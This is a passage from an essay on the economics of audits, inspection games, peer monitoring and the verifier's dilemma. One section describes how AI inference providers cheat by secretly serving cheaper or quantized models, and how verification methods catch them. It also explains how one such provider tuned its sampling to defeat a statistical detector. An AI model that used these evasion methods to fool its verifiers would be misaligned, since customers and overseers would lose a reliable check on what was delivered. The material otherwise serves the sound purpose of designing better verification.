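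The higher punishment reduced inspection, as Tsebelis had predicted, but it also reduced theft. In *Crime and Punishment*, an earlier talk on the experiment, Rauhut (2006) estimated that theft fell by about 21 percentage points and inspection by about 15. The prediction was a 63-point fall in inspection and no change in theft.

The two departures from the theory are consistent with each other. Under the low punishment, inspectors checked too rarely, so stealing was profitable and inspectees stole more than half of the time. Under the high punishment, inspectors checked too often, and inspectees stole less. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deterred theft because people reason imperfectly about their opponents. They simulated agents that played the same game with random errors in either learning about others or making decisions, and judged that people make both kinds of error.

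Fifteen periods at each level may also have been too few for people's behavior to settle. In the sessions that started with the low punishment, theft rose by about 19 points over 15 periods, and Rauhut found that people learned only slowly in this game. The experiment therefore supports heavier penalties for deterring people over a short time, but gives less support for using them on software agents, which may learn faster than students. An auditing program that calculated its best audit rate exactly would cut back its audits as soon as a heavier penalty made them unprofitable, removing much of the deterrence.

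### What Tsebelis's critics said

Other critics objected to the game itself. In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), a debate between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, Bianco argued for a repeated game and Ordeshook for one with more than two players. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) accepted Tsebelis's point about strategic opponents but found that his result about penalties holds only in some cases. This fits Ostrom's account of water theft on irrigation systems.

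Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, found that the result holds only if the choices are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough. If the institution makes a large cut in the penalty, for example from 8 to 0.5, agents gain from cheating even when an audit is certain, so everyone cheats.

The effect of a larger penalty also depends on how the cost of auditing changes with the number of audits. In the game above, every audit costs 0.5, so the auditor is willing to do any number of audits once 10% of members cheat. Suppose instead that each additional audit costs more than the one before, and that the last one costs 0.5 when the auditor checks 10% of members but 0.25 when it checks 5%. With a penalty of 8, the audit rate and the cheating rate are both still 10%. With a penalty of 16, a 5% audit rate is enough to keep cheating in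 check. The last audit then costs 0.25, so the auditor breaks even when only 5% of members cheat. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the cheating. Tsebelis's result is a reason to expect auditors to respond to penalties, but it doesn't show that penalties are useless in general.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other condition concerns the order of play. The result fails if the policy-maker moves first.

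### Announcing the rate

An inspector moves first when it announces how often it will inspect and commits to that rate. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey of a field that grew out of arms control in the 1960s, calls this inspector leadership. In von Stengel's version, a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the inspectee can verify, determines whether an inspection takes place in each period.

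If the pool announces an audit rate of 10%, a member expects to gain exactly nothing by cheating and might cheat or comply. At 10.1%, it expects to lose 0.008 by cheating, so it complies. The audit rate is almost the same as in the game without an announcement, but cheating falls from 10% to zero. In a group of ten this is worth about one unit a round, twice what the pool spends on audits. Penalties also work as Becker expected once the rate is fixed in advance, because the auditor can no longer respond to a heavier penalty by auditing less. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended the approach to inspections that can raise false alarms and found that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee still complies.

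Von Stengel's proof assumes that, at the announced audit rate, the inspector is better off if the inspectee complies. This assumption fails for an auditor paid 5 for each catch. If everyone complies, the auditor pays for audits that find nothing and loses 0.05 per member per round, whereas it breaks even without committing to a rate. The members as a group do gain from compliance, so they should set the rate and pay the auditor for auditing rather than for catches.

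The members are then tempted to skip the announced audits, because an audit cannot recover what a cheat withheld once the round is over, and audits look like wasted money if nobody cheats. If the institution could skip them unnoticed, everyone would be back in the game without commitment. Members therefore need to be able to confirm afterwards that the lottery had the announced odds and that the audits took place, without being able to predict who will be audited.

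A pool may also lack the budget to deter everyone. Suppose its budget covers an average audit rate of only 5%. Announcing 5% for everyone deters nobody, since a member would still gain 0.4 by cheating. If the pool instead picks half of the members at random each round, tells them that they face a 10% chance of an audit, and tells the others that they face none, five members contribute instead of none, and the group's total rises from 10 to 15. *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2022) studies the general problem of spreading limited enforcement over several places and choosing what to tell people about it.

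Evidence from Italian taxation suggests that this kind of openness can lead firms to declare more. The tax authority disclosed thresholds above which a firm's risk of audit was lower. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) found that firms clustered just above them, and estimated that declared revenues were 6.3 to 7.7% higher than they would have been with secret thresholds. When a reform widened the gap in audit risk, firms above the threshold tended to comply less and firms below it to comply more. Reported profits in the affected sectors still rose by an average of 16.2% over six years.

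### Secret rates and members who probe

Keeping the level of enforcement secret can save money if members overestimate the risk of being caught. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) model a population in which some people know the true enforcement effort and others rely on a fixed impression unless the authority reveals it. The authority does best to enforce little and say nothing if enough people rely on impressions, and otherwise to enforce a lot and announce it. Agents that interact with an institution for hundreds of rounds are unlikely to keep a fixed impression, and they can test it by cheating.

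Marinovic and Szydlowski (2019), in *Monitoring with Career Concerns*, model an agent that tests its monitor in this way, without knowing whether the monitor can detect cheating. Each time the agent cheats without consequence, it becomes more confident that the monitor is ineffective. A short-sighted agent cheats when the probability it assigns to the monitor being capable falls below B/(λK), where B is the gain from cheating, λ the rate at which a capable monitor detects it and K the penalty. This is the deterrence condition with the agent's uncertainty added. If the monitor keeps up its skills, an agent that thinks ahead has a higher threshold, because an undetected offence also teaches it something about the monitor that it can use later.

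A member facing a secret audit rate is in much the same position. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the rate is 20% and a 40% chance that the institution never audits. The average rate is 12%, above the 10% needed for deterrence, so a short-sighted member complies. But a member that expects to stay for twenty more rounds can gain on average by cheating until caught. If there are no audits, it gains 16. If the rate is 20%, it cheats for about five rounds, incurs the penalty of 8, and ends up about 4 worse off. The average gain is 4 (0.4 × 16 − 0.6 × 4). Complying would be the better choice only if the member were at least 80% sure of the higher rate. An announced rate just above 10% would deter this member with fewer audits, because it would have nothing to learn by cheating.

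The number of agents under one monitor also affects how much they test it by cheating. Marinovic and Szydlowski find that if the monitor can punish each agent separately, each cheats less, because all of them learn from any undetected offence and so leave the testing to one another. If the monitor can only punish the whole group, agents cheat more, because the others bear part of the penalty for each agent's offence.

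Replacing the monitor after a fixed term also reduces probing, since an agent has less time to profit from what it learns about that monitor. An institution that keeps its audit rate secret could get a similar effect by changing the rate at random intervals, which would make members' earlier tests a poor guide to the current rate. It would still have to audit often enough to deter members who had not yet tested the new rate.

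## Cheap checks that decide where costly audits go

An institution can use what it already knows about its members to decide whom to audit, rather than choosing by a lottery in which everyone has the same chance. It can consider what members declare they have, whether their contributions look odd beside those of their neighbours, and whether they have cheated before.

### Auditing only the low reports

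*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models two people who want to share the risk of an uncertain income. Only the earner sees the amount. The other person can find it out through an audit, which uses up part of the income. Before the income arrives, they agree which incomes will lead to an audit and how much the earner will pay in each case.

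The agreement has to work even if the earner lies whenever lying is profitable. If the payment without an audit varied with income, the earner would always claim an income with the smallest payment. The payment must therefore be the same for all unaudited incomes. The earner must also be willing to request an audit when the agreement calls for one, so the payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than that fixed amount. Townsend found that the best agreement of this kind calls for audits only when income is below a cutoff. Ordinary debt works this way. A firm pays its lenders a fixed sum, and they inspect its books only if it declares that it cannot pay. Economists call the general problem costly state verification.

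In an energy grid where households owe the grid all the energy they have available, a household gains only by understating that amount. Suppose each household is equally likely to have 1 unit or 0.5 units. A household that declares 1 and feeds it in needs no audit. One that has 1 and declares 0.5 keeps half a unit and gains 0.4. If the institution audits every declaration of 0.5, nobody lies, but it audits half of the households on average, at a cost of 0.25 per household per round.

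When members report needs instead, they gain by overstating them, so the institution has to watch for high reports. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study an institution that divides a good among claimants and can audit only some of them. The best rule sets a cutoff on the reported claims and combines targeted random audits with allocations that differ from the institution's ideal ones.

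### Why random audits cost less than certain ones

Auditing every low declaration is far more than deterrence requires. If a household caught lying loses 8, as in the eight-round suspension, a 5% chance of an audit is enough to cancel a gain of 0.4 from lying. The institution then spends 0.0125 per household per round, a twentieth of the cost of auditing every low declaration.

Townsend pointed out this weakness in his own scheme. In his example there are two possible incomes, and the agreement requires an audit whenever someone claims the lower one. A high earner who made that claim would lose everything, which is much worse than telling the truth. The two people can therefore lower the chance of an audit slightly and save part of its cost without tempting the high earner to lie. Townsend conceded that this limits the force of his results about audits that are certain to happen.

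Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, showed that, in very general circumstances, the best scheme audits some reports at random and rewards people whose audits show that they told the truth. The reward helps because a liar can never collect it. Suppose the grid charges 0.1 to every household that declares 0.5 and uses the money to reward those whose audits confirm the declaration. A liar now gains 0.3 instead of 0.4, so the institution can cut the audit rate on low declarations from 5% to 3.75%. Each confirmed household receives 2.67, so an honest household breaks even on average.

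The household does face a gamble, however, since it pays 0.1 in about half of the rounds and occasionally wins a large sum. A small fee hardly matters to a risk-averse household, but a large one could harm it more than the saved audits are worth.

### Checking everyone, then auditing those flagged

A cheap check gives the institution information that does not depend on what members say. In a pool of 1,000, the earlier check flagged 80 of the 100 cheats and 45 of the 900 honest members. Suppose this check costs 0.02 per member and the institution audits only the 125 members it flagged.

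| Scheme | Members audited | Cost per member | Cheats caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit everyone | 1,000 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Check everyone, audit those flagged | 125 | 0.0825 | 80 |
| Random audits for the same money | 165 | 0.0825 | 16.5 |
| Random audits that catch as many | 800 | 0.4 | 80 |

The cost of 0.0825 is 0.02 for the check plus 0.0625 for the audits. For the same money, the two-stage scheme catches almost five times as many cheats as random audits do. The audits also clear the 45 honest members, including the households with shaded roofs, which a second round of the same check would flag again.

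An institution that only wants to deter cheating can spend less by auditing only some of the members the check flags. With a penalty of 8, auditing one flagged member in eight gives a cheat a 10% chance of being caught, which meets the deterrence condition. If everyone then complies, the check flags only the 5% of members it mistakes for cheats, and the total cost is about 0.023 per member per round, compared with 0.05 for random audits alone.

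The advantage shrinks as penalties grow, because the institution pays for the check every round, however few audits it needs. Above a penalty of about 19, random audits alone are cheaper. In the earlier examples, a patient member could lose at most 19 through exclusion, so the check is worth its cost for almost any penalty that such a pool can impose.

### Members who learn the threshold

These figures assume that cheats do not know how the check works. Suppose it flags any household that feeds in more than 0.3 units below the average of similar neighbours. A household that has 1 unit and knows the rule can feed in 0.7 and gain 0.24 every round without being flagged. If all its neighbours do the same, the average falls to 0.7, and a household can then feed in as little as 0.4. The average can keep falling until nobody contributes anything, without the check flagging a single household.

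Something similar happened in American medicine. From 2007 to 2019, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, flagged kidney transplant centres whose survival rates fell below a threshold. A flagged centre faced a rigorous review and could lose its Medicare contract. Akin and Heumann, in *Optimal Costly Oversight with Investment and Cream-Skimming*, report that outcomes improved, especially at the weakest centres. But centres that expected to be flagged also took high-risk patients off their waiting lists and turned down high-risk kidneys. The agency ended the scheme because of these responses, the cost and the lack of useful feedback.

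Akin and Heumann then worked out the best policy for a regulator that sees only a centre's average survival rate. Under this policy, the regulator never flags centres that are good enough, but weaker centres still select their patients and stronger ones invest too little. A better flagging rule can therefore reduce this kind of gaming but cannot end it while the regulator relies on the average alone.

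Audits are based on what a member did, so staying under the threshold offers no protection from them. To deter households from withholding 0.3 units, the pool must also audit unflagged members at random. With a penalty of 8, a 3% chance of audit is enough, at a cost of 0.015 per member. But if the penalty is proportional to the amount withheld, the penalty for withholding 0.3 units is only 2.4, and the pool needs to audit 10% of unflagged members, the same rate it would need without the check.

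Random audits also let the institution find cheating that its check misses. If it audits only flagged members, it finds only cheating that the check can detect. Findings will fall as members learn to avoid flags, and the institution may conclude that cheating has fallen.

If the chance of an audit rises gradually with the apparent shortfall instead of jumping at a threshold, households can no longer safely withhold just under the threshold. *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) analyses a seller who charges different groups different prices and can only imperfectly verify which group a buyer belongs to. Lies about similar groups are the hardest to detect. Under the best prices, the risk of being caught exactly offsets the gain from claiming to be in a cheaper group. A pool could similarly set the chance of an audit at 10% for an apparent shortfall of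 one unit, 3% for 0.3 and 1% for 0.1. With a penalty of 8, a household would then break even at every level of withholding, and slightly higher rates would deter it. Some random audits are still necessary, because a household that has an unusually good day can keep the surplus without any apparent shortfall.

### Targeting by record

A member's history can also decide how often the institution audits it. Winston Harrington proposed a scheme of this kind in 1988 to explain why many American firms obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines low. The regulator puts firms into two groups and inspects the second more often. If an inspector catches a firm in the first group breaking the rules, it moves to the second. It can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

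Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme with 114 students. Participants in the first group had a 20% chance of being inspected and were fined 50 if caught violating. In the second group, the chance was 50% and the fine 300. If an inspection found a participant in the second group compliant, that participant had a 90% chance of returning to the first. In one version of the game, complying cost 200 a round. Each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another.

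In the second group, complying costs 200 and the expected fine for cheating is 150, so a participant considering only the current round would cheat. But a participant who keeps cheating stays in that group and pays an average of 1,500 over the rest of the game. One who complies has a 45% chance each round of returning to the first group, where the expected fine for cheating is only 10 a round, though cheating there risks being sent back. Starting from the second group, a participant who complies there and cheats in the first group pays about 877 over the rest of the game, so complying is worth the extra 50.

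The scheme works when penalties are capped because the move to the second group adds to the fine, and the chance of returning rewards compliance. Under the rules of the experiment, the theory predicts that participants spend 31% of their rounds in the second group and comply in all of those rounds, with inspections in 29% of rounds overall. If inspectors instead visited everyone half of the time and fined violators 300, the same participants would never comply. The chance of returning has to be high enough, though. If it were 10% after a clean inspection, complying only in the second group would cost about 1,737, which is more than cheating all the time.

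Participants complied 11% of the time in the first group and 63% in the second, where the theory predicts 0% and 100%. Clark and colleagues had earlier found 12% and 75% in a similar treatment. Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap by supposing that people usually, but not always, choose the more profitable option. They also cite field evidence that regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for one or two quarters after catching them in violation, and that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites slightly deterred later violations.

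The scheme has a weakness for a pool that wants all its members to comply all the time. A member who always complies loses nothing by moving to the second group, because audits there find nothing, so the threat of the move works only on members who expect to profit from cheating in the first group. To keep everyone compliant, the first group's audits and fines must meet the deterrence condition, or the second group must be unpleasant for compliant members too, for instance by giving them smaller allocations.

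Members also need a way out of close auditing because audits make mistakes. Greenberg (1984) added a third group for habitual offenders, from which nobody returns, and found that it could greatly reduce violations. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspections sometimes find compliant firms guilty, every firm eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator inspects them all in every period. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objected that Harrington assumed all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. If the regulator does not know these costs, Harrington's results do not necessarily hold. An open institution has the same problem because it cannot see what its members would gain by cheating.

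### Providers that serve a cheaper model

Some open networks pay strangers to run AI models. A customer chooses a model, and a provider runs it on its own machines and returns the answer. The provider can save money by running a smaller model, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers with less precision. This is under-contribution, because the provider delivers less computation than it promised. The customer sees only the text.

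Customers can check statistically whether the text they receive came from the model they requested. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes such a test for relays, intermediaries that pass requests on to a model's maker. The test sends five fixed prompts many times and compares the answers with a stored fingerprint of the genuine model. An audit of 250 requests costs $0.003 to $0.048, plus a one-time $0.06 to $0.96 to build the fingerprint. The test succeeded almost every time for Claude and GPT models, even with the fewest requests tried.

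Providers can also cheat on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends a fraction of them to a cheaper model, which no single answer reveals. Honest providers use different settings, so a test has to tolerate a range of normal answers. Tests calibrated to that range failed to detect a provider that switched models on 10% of 200 requests. *API-TAIL* instead counts the answers that would be extremely surprising from the promised model.

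In a newer form of under-delivery, a relay accepts payment for long reasoning but asks the model for less. The test in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) compares pairs of requests and needs no fingerprint. It worked for 20 of 27 models when the relay added delays to mimic long reasoning. The cheapest audit took about seven pairs of requests and cost $0.001, but an audit on some harder problems would cost more than $10.

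Re-running an answer on a trusted copy of the model gives stronger evidence, but honest copies can produce different text because of small rounding differences between machines. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the same input, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

Their method allows for this noise. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using random numbers to choose among the likely ones. If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they should make nearly the same choices. The checker runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model once and measures, for each token, how far the provider's choice falls short of the one it would have made. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and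 flags the provider if the average is too high.

The three approaches that Karvonen and colleagues compared differ in how much text they need to detect a copy quantized to 4 bits:

| Method | Text needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical score of how likely the text is | About 5 to 10 times as much as with a shared seed | The provider can adjust its settings to pass |
| Re-running with a shared seed | About 300 tokens | Very small changes are hard to tell from differences in hardware |
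| Comparing the model's internal states | 2 tokens | The provider must send extra data, and could have written the text some other way |

The statistical score has the same weakness as the threshold in the energy grid. When a provider with a quantized model adjusted the randomness of its answers until the average score looked normal, detection fell almost to chance. The shared-seed method still detected the change, because matching an average does not make individual tokens match. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On one of the three models, with a mix of honest machines, the basic shared-seed method missed a slight increase in randomness that the statistical score detected.

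Re-running an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. Estimates of the saving vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this processing is three to five times the speed of writing, while *VeriLLM* (2025) estimates that verification in its open network takes about 1% of the original computation. The checker needs its own copy of the model, so this method works for openly published models but not for private ones. Customers who use a private model through a relay have to rely on statistical tests.

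A network need not re-run many answers to catch a provider that cheats regularly. If each re-run settles whether an answer is genuine, re-running 29 random answers gives a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, whether it serves a thousand answers or a billion. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives a less favourable example, in which a check that detects only 1% of bad answers but never accuses an honest provider must be run about 3,000 times. With conclusive re-runs, the network would still need to re-run a larger share of a small provider's answers, about a quarter if the provider serves only 100 before leaving.

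Existing networks combine these methods. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a design in which a few randomly chosen nodes re-run some answers as light audits, which carry no penalty. If someone disputes an answer, a larger committee re-runs it, and a two-thirds majority can take part of the provider's deposit. Gonka, another open network, checks a random sample of each provider's work and checks less of it as the provider's reputation rises. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, a provider can lose part of its deposit for invalid answers only once per epoch, the network's accounting period. After that, more invalid answers in the same epoch don't reduce its deposit further, so the effect on its reputation matters more.

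Another problem is that taking only part of a deposit makes the next penalty smaller. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) analyse this in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. The networks they survey re-run about 0.5 to 1% of answers and take 10 to 25% of the deposit for a bad one. Suppose a provider with a deposit of 100 faces a 1% chance of an audit and would lose 20% if caught. The expected penalty is 0.2, enough to deter a provider that saves 0.2 by cheating. After one finding, the deposit is 80 and the expected penalty is 0.16, but the saving is still 0.2, so cheating becomes profitable. They estimate that providers on three existing networks could raise their income by 1.5 to 8% by exploiting this. Taking the whole deposit would remove the problem, but an honest provider would then lose it all after a single false alarm.

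One proposal uses a suspicion score to decide which providers to audit. The score is based on easily collected signals, such as unusual wording, changes in response time and disagreement with other providers on the same request. Older signals gradually count for less, so a provider that stops raising suspicion can return to a low score. The chance of an audit starts from a fixed minimum and rises with the score. In one calculation, making the chance rise steeply with the score cut the minimum audit rate from 37% to 14.5%. That calculation assumed much smaller deposits than existing networks hold, and with deposits closer to theirs the score made no difference to the minimum rate. A provider that found a cheaper model matching the promised one on every signal would face only the minimum rate of random audits. The proposal's main model also assumes that whoever re-runs the answers reports the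 result honestly.

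## Paying members to watch one another

A self-governing pool may have only its own members to carry out checks. Suppose one of ten members withholds its unit every round, so that each of the others loses 0.2 a round, and an audit costs 0.5. If the audit makes the cheat contribute for one round, the group gains 1, twice the cost of the audit, but the auditor gets back only 0.2. If the cheat contributes for three rounds, the auditor ends up 0.1 ahead, but it would have been 0.6 ahead if someone else had done the audit. Each member therefore prefers to leave the auditing to others. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem, because members free-ride on the enforcement that should stop free-riding.

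Paying for monitoring out of contributions leaves less for other uses. Fines are an unreliable source of payment in an open system, because a member can escape them by leaving and returning under another name. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern et al., 2018) proposes a scheme that needs neither contributions nor fines. Members pay one another in tokens, which can only be used to buy access to the system.

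### A token for every post

Their example is a website where agents post content under rules that forbid, for instance, copyrighted images. Agents sign their posts, so the site knows who submitted what. In each round the site picks one agent at random to post something. Getting a post published is worth 1 to that agent, and checking someone else's post costs the checker a smaller amount, α. The round then has four steps:

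1. The agent pays one token, which goes to another agent picked at random. An agent without tokens cannot post.
2. All agents with fewer than k tokens volunteer to check the post, and a lottery picks one of them as monitor.
3. If the post keeps the rules, the site publishes it and the monitor receives nothing.
4. If the post breaks the rules, the site discards it. Another agent, picked at random from those with enough tokens, pays the monitor a reward.

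The threshold k comes from the agents' own interests. Agents are willing to do some checking when they have few tokens, because they risk having none when their turn to post comes. Once they have many, they won't need another for a long time, so the effort isn't worth it.

A monitor earns 1/b tokens for each violation it finds, where b is the share of posts that break the rules. If 20% of posts break the rules, the reward is 5 tokens. A monitor then finds a violation in one check out of five on average, so it earns an average of one token per check, which is the price of one post.

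The total number of tokens must stay constant. If there are too many, most agents are above the threshold and nobody volunteers, and if there are too few, agents often cannot pay to post. If the site collected the payments and paid the rewards itself, a reward of 4 tokens instead of 5 would shrink the total, because the site would take in 100 tokens for every 100 posts and pay out only 80. Even with a reward of 5, the total would vary by chance. If monitors found 26 violations in 100 posts instead of 20, the site would pay out 130 tokens and add 30 to circulation. The total cannot change when agents pay one another directly.

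A random agent, rather than the one that broke the rules, pays the reward. If offenders had to pay, every agent would need six tokens before it could safely post, one for the post and five for a possible reward. When violations are accidental, all agents pay the same on average under either rule, so charging a random agent may be less unfair than it seems.

### Accidental and deliberate violations

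Alechina and colleagues first consider agents that break the rules only by accident. They prove that if the agents are numerous and patient enough, there is a threshold at which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently. Monitors then check every post and catch every violation, since checks in the model never miss one. In another stable outcome, nobody checks anything, because an agent gains nothing by volunteering if tokens are never scarce. The site can avoid this outcome by announcing the threshold and asking agents to use it.

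Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the rules on purpose, for the same reason as in the inspection game. Suppose a bad post is worth κ > 1 to its author, unless it is discarded, in which case it is worth nothing. If monitors caught every bad post, no agent would submit one. Monitors would then earn nothing and stop checking, and bad posts would benefit their authors again. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, adds that a volunteer would report finding no violation without looking.

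Third, the site can still make bad posts as rare as it likes. It sends only a share 1 − 1/κ of posts to a monitor, and chooses them after they are submitted. If a bad post is worth κ = 2 to its author, the site checks half of all posts. The author of a bad post then receives 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 1, the same as a good post, so an author that cares only about its payoff has no reason to prefer either.

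The site also chooses a tolerable share of bad posts, β*, and sets the reward at 1/β* tokens. With a target of 1%, a monitor earns 100 tokens for each violation it finds, and again averages one token per check. This works only if the actual share stays near 1%, so the site adjusts its checking to the share β that it has observed so far:

chance of a check = 1 − β*/(βκ)

If the share of bad posts rises to 2%, the site checks 75% of posts, and a bad post is worth 0.5 on average. If the share falls to 0.8%, the site checks 37.5% of posts, and a bad post is worth 1.25. Either way, authors have a reason to move back towards 1%. Alechina and colleagues call it perverse that the site wants some agents to break the rules, but monitors would otherwise have nothing to find. At 1%, about half of the bad posts go unchecked, so about 0.5% of submissions are published violations.

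Checking is not always worth its cost. If a bad post is worth 2 to its author and a check costs 0.1, the scheme makes the site and its users better off in total only if each published violation causes more than 1.05 in harm.

### Token supply, coalitions and newcomers

Alechina and colleagues simulated the accidental case with a threshold of 5, an average of two tokens per agent and a violation rate of 20%. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the theoretical prediction over a million rounds. With 100 agents, it strayed about ten times as far, which they thought might still be tolerable. When they started from an extreme distribution, where every agent had either no tokens or nine, the system settled after about five rounds per agent. All the simulated agents followed the threshold rule, so these runs show that the token supply is stable but do not test whether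 agents would choose to follow the rule.

The lower the target violation rate, the larger the reward must be. At a target of 1%, the agent that pays the reward needs 100 tokens, and in a system of 1,000 agents with 2,000 tokens, at most 20 agents could have that many. The site could instead take one token from each of many agents. Alechina and colleagues tried this at the 20% rate, with five agents paying one token each. More agents ended up without tokens, but the distribution was just as stable.

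Agents might also cheat in groups. One could submit a bad post so that a friend finds it and collects the reward. This gains the group nothing on average, because lotteries choose both the monitor and the agent that pays, so a member is as likely to pay the reward as to receive it. A group benefits more if a monitor approves a friend's bad post without checking it. In a group of m among n agents, a member's post goes to a friend with probability (m − 1)/n, and the site can compensate by checking more often as long as this probability is below the target share of bad posts. With 1,000 agents and a target of 1%, the scheme withstands groups of up to ten. If three monitors must all approve each post, it withstands groups of up to 217, but checking each post then takes three times the work.

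To prevent agents from lying about how many tokens they have, each agent keeps a record of every agent's balance, and the system stops if the records disagree. No group profits by falsifying a balance, but a single agent that wants to do damage can halt the system. Standard methods for reaching agreement among computers prevent this if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious.

New agents start without tokens, because an agent given some could spend them, leave, and return under another name for more. A newcomer can earn tokens by checking posts or wait to receive another agent's payment by chance, so an agent that never checks posts can still post occasionally. If membership doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while the number of tokens stays at 2,000, the average holding falls from two to one, so the system doubles every balance.

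### Evidence that others can check

The token scheme assumes that a monitor who finds a violation can prove it to everyone with almost no effort. A monitor then has no reason to make false accusations, because they earn nothing, and a monitor acting alone has no reason to hide a real violation, because that would forfeit the reward. The assumption suits copyrighted images but not withheld energy, because an auditor who says that a household's battery was full last Tuesday has no evidence to show the other members.

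The scheme also covers only rules that forbid a single act, which it enforces by stopping the act before it takes effect. The site can discard a bad post, and losing the post is the author's only punishment. A pool usually discovers a missing contribution after the round is over, too late to discard anything. To deter withholding, it would need a separate sanction, which the scheme was designed to avoid. The scheme is therefore better suited to networks that can inspect work before accepting it than to an energy grid.

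### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central operator, have the same problem. On some blockchains, computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. The other miners are supposed to check the block before building on it. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, note that miners on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, received nothing for checking. A miner that does a long check falls behind in the race for the next block, but one that skips it may build on a block that others reject and lose its reward. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the verifier's dilemma and concluded that rational miners have good reason to accept unvalidated blocks.

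*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposes letting miners challenge faulty blocks, rewarding them for finding errors and penalizing them for false alarms. The reward stops working once errors become rare, which is the weakness Alechina and colleagues found. In *It Takes Two* (2024), Zhao, Chen and Zhou prove a similar result for blockchains. If verifiers can report only success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking costs something, then no system of payments has a stable outcome in which all provers and verifiers are certain to act honestly.

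TrueBit, a system for buying computation through Ethereum, was designed to avoid this by planting errors. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) explain in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* why simpler payments fail. Verifiers paid for every check can collect the money without checking, and those paid only for finding errors will not check unless they expect some. TrueBit therefore makes the agent that solves a task submit a wrong answer in about one of every thousand tasks. Verifiers cannot tell when this will happen, and a verifier that reports the planted error wins a jackpot. The jackpot must be at least a thousand times the fair payment for one check, which is the same 1/b reward with a violation rate of one in a thousand.

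Planted errors avoid the impossibility result because they give monitors something to find even when every member is honest. Alechina and colleagues' scheme depends on real violations, some of which do harm. An energy grid could plant shortfalls by secretly asking a few households to withhold a unit and revealing the request after the audit. If one audit in a hundred found a planted shortfall, a reward of 50 for each find would cover the 0.5 cost of each audit. The pool would pay the same on average as if it paid for every audit, but a monitor that never looked would earn nothing.

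The jackpots are TrueBit's main weakness. A solver that knows its answer is wrong could pose as a verifier and collect the jackpot. With a deposit of 10 and an expected jackpot of 1,000, it would gain 990 without doing anything useful, so TrueBit requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot. Teutsch and Reitwießner also estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of a task's cost to fund the checking.

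TrueBit also has a way to produce the evidence that the token scheme assumes is easy to get. When a solver and a verifier disagree about an answer, they compare records of the computation to find the first step at which their results differ. If each round divides the disputed stretch into ten, nine rounds narrow a billion steps to one, which Ethereum's miners can easily check. This works because anyone can repeat a computation, so it would not settle disputes about events that can't be repeated, such as past weather.

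Zhao and colleagues point out that planted errors are not enough when reported errors are hard to confirm, because whoever judges the reports may also be lazy or dishonest. They suggest having two verifiers check the same work without seeing each other's reports, and paying each according to how the two reports compare. They show that payments can be set so that an honest verifier covers the cost of checking and one that doesn't check cannot expect to profit. This guarantee holds only if the other verifier is honest, and the scheme still needs planted errors.

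### Paying people to report colleagues

All of these schemes assume that a monitor weighs only rewards and effort, but people may also care about how their reports affect others. Fiorin (2023), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, tested this in a field experiment with Afghanistan's Ministry of Education, which had a serious problem with absent staff. In 2018, surveyors phoned 2,040 employees of 151 schools and asked each whether ten named colleagues had worked every day of the previous week. Seven of the ten had been absent when inspectors visited unannounced some months before.

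Fiorin offered some participants 100 afghanis of phone credit, about two hours' pay, for each absent colleague they reported. Separately, he promised some that their answers would be used only for research, and told others that the ministry might receive the names and impose penalties. He forwarded no names. The table shows the share of participants who reported at least one colleague absent in the previous week.

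| What participants heard about penalties | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues will not be penalised | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Colleagues might be penalised | 15.2% | 10.5% |

Without rewards, the prospect of penalties more than doubled reporting, which suggests that many participants wanted the ministry to act on absence. This fits Ostrom's finding that members police one another more than theory predicts. The reward nearly doubled reporting when a report could harm nobody, but cut reporting by about a third when a report could harm a colleague. Fiorin infers that the reward was neither too small to matter nor offensive in itself, and that people objected to taking money for harming a colleague. In a later survey of school employees, 42% thought that unpaid reporting was wrong and 69% had reservations about paid reporting. The reward reduced reporting only in schools where most employees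 opposed it.

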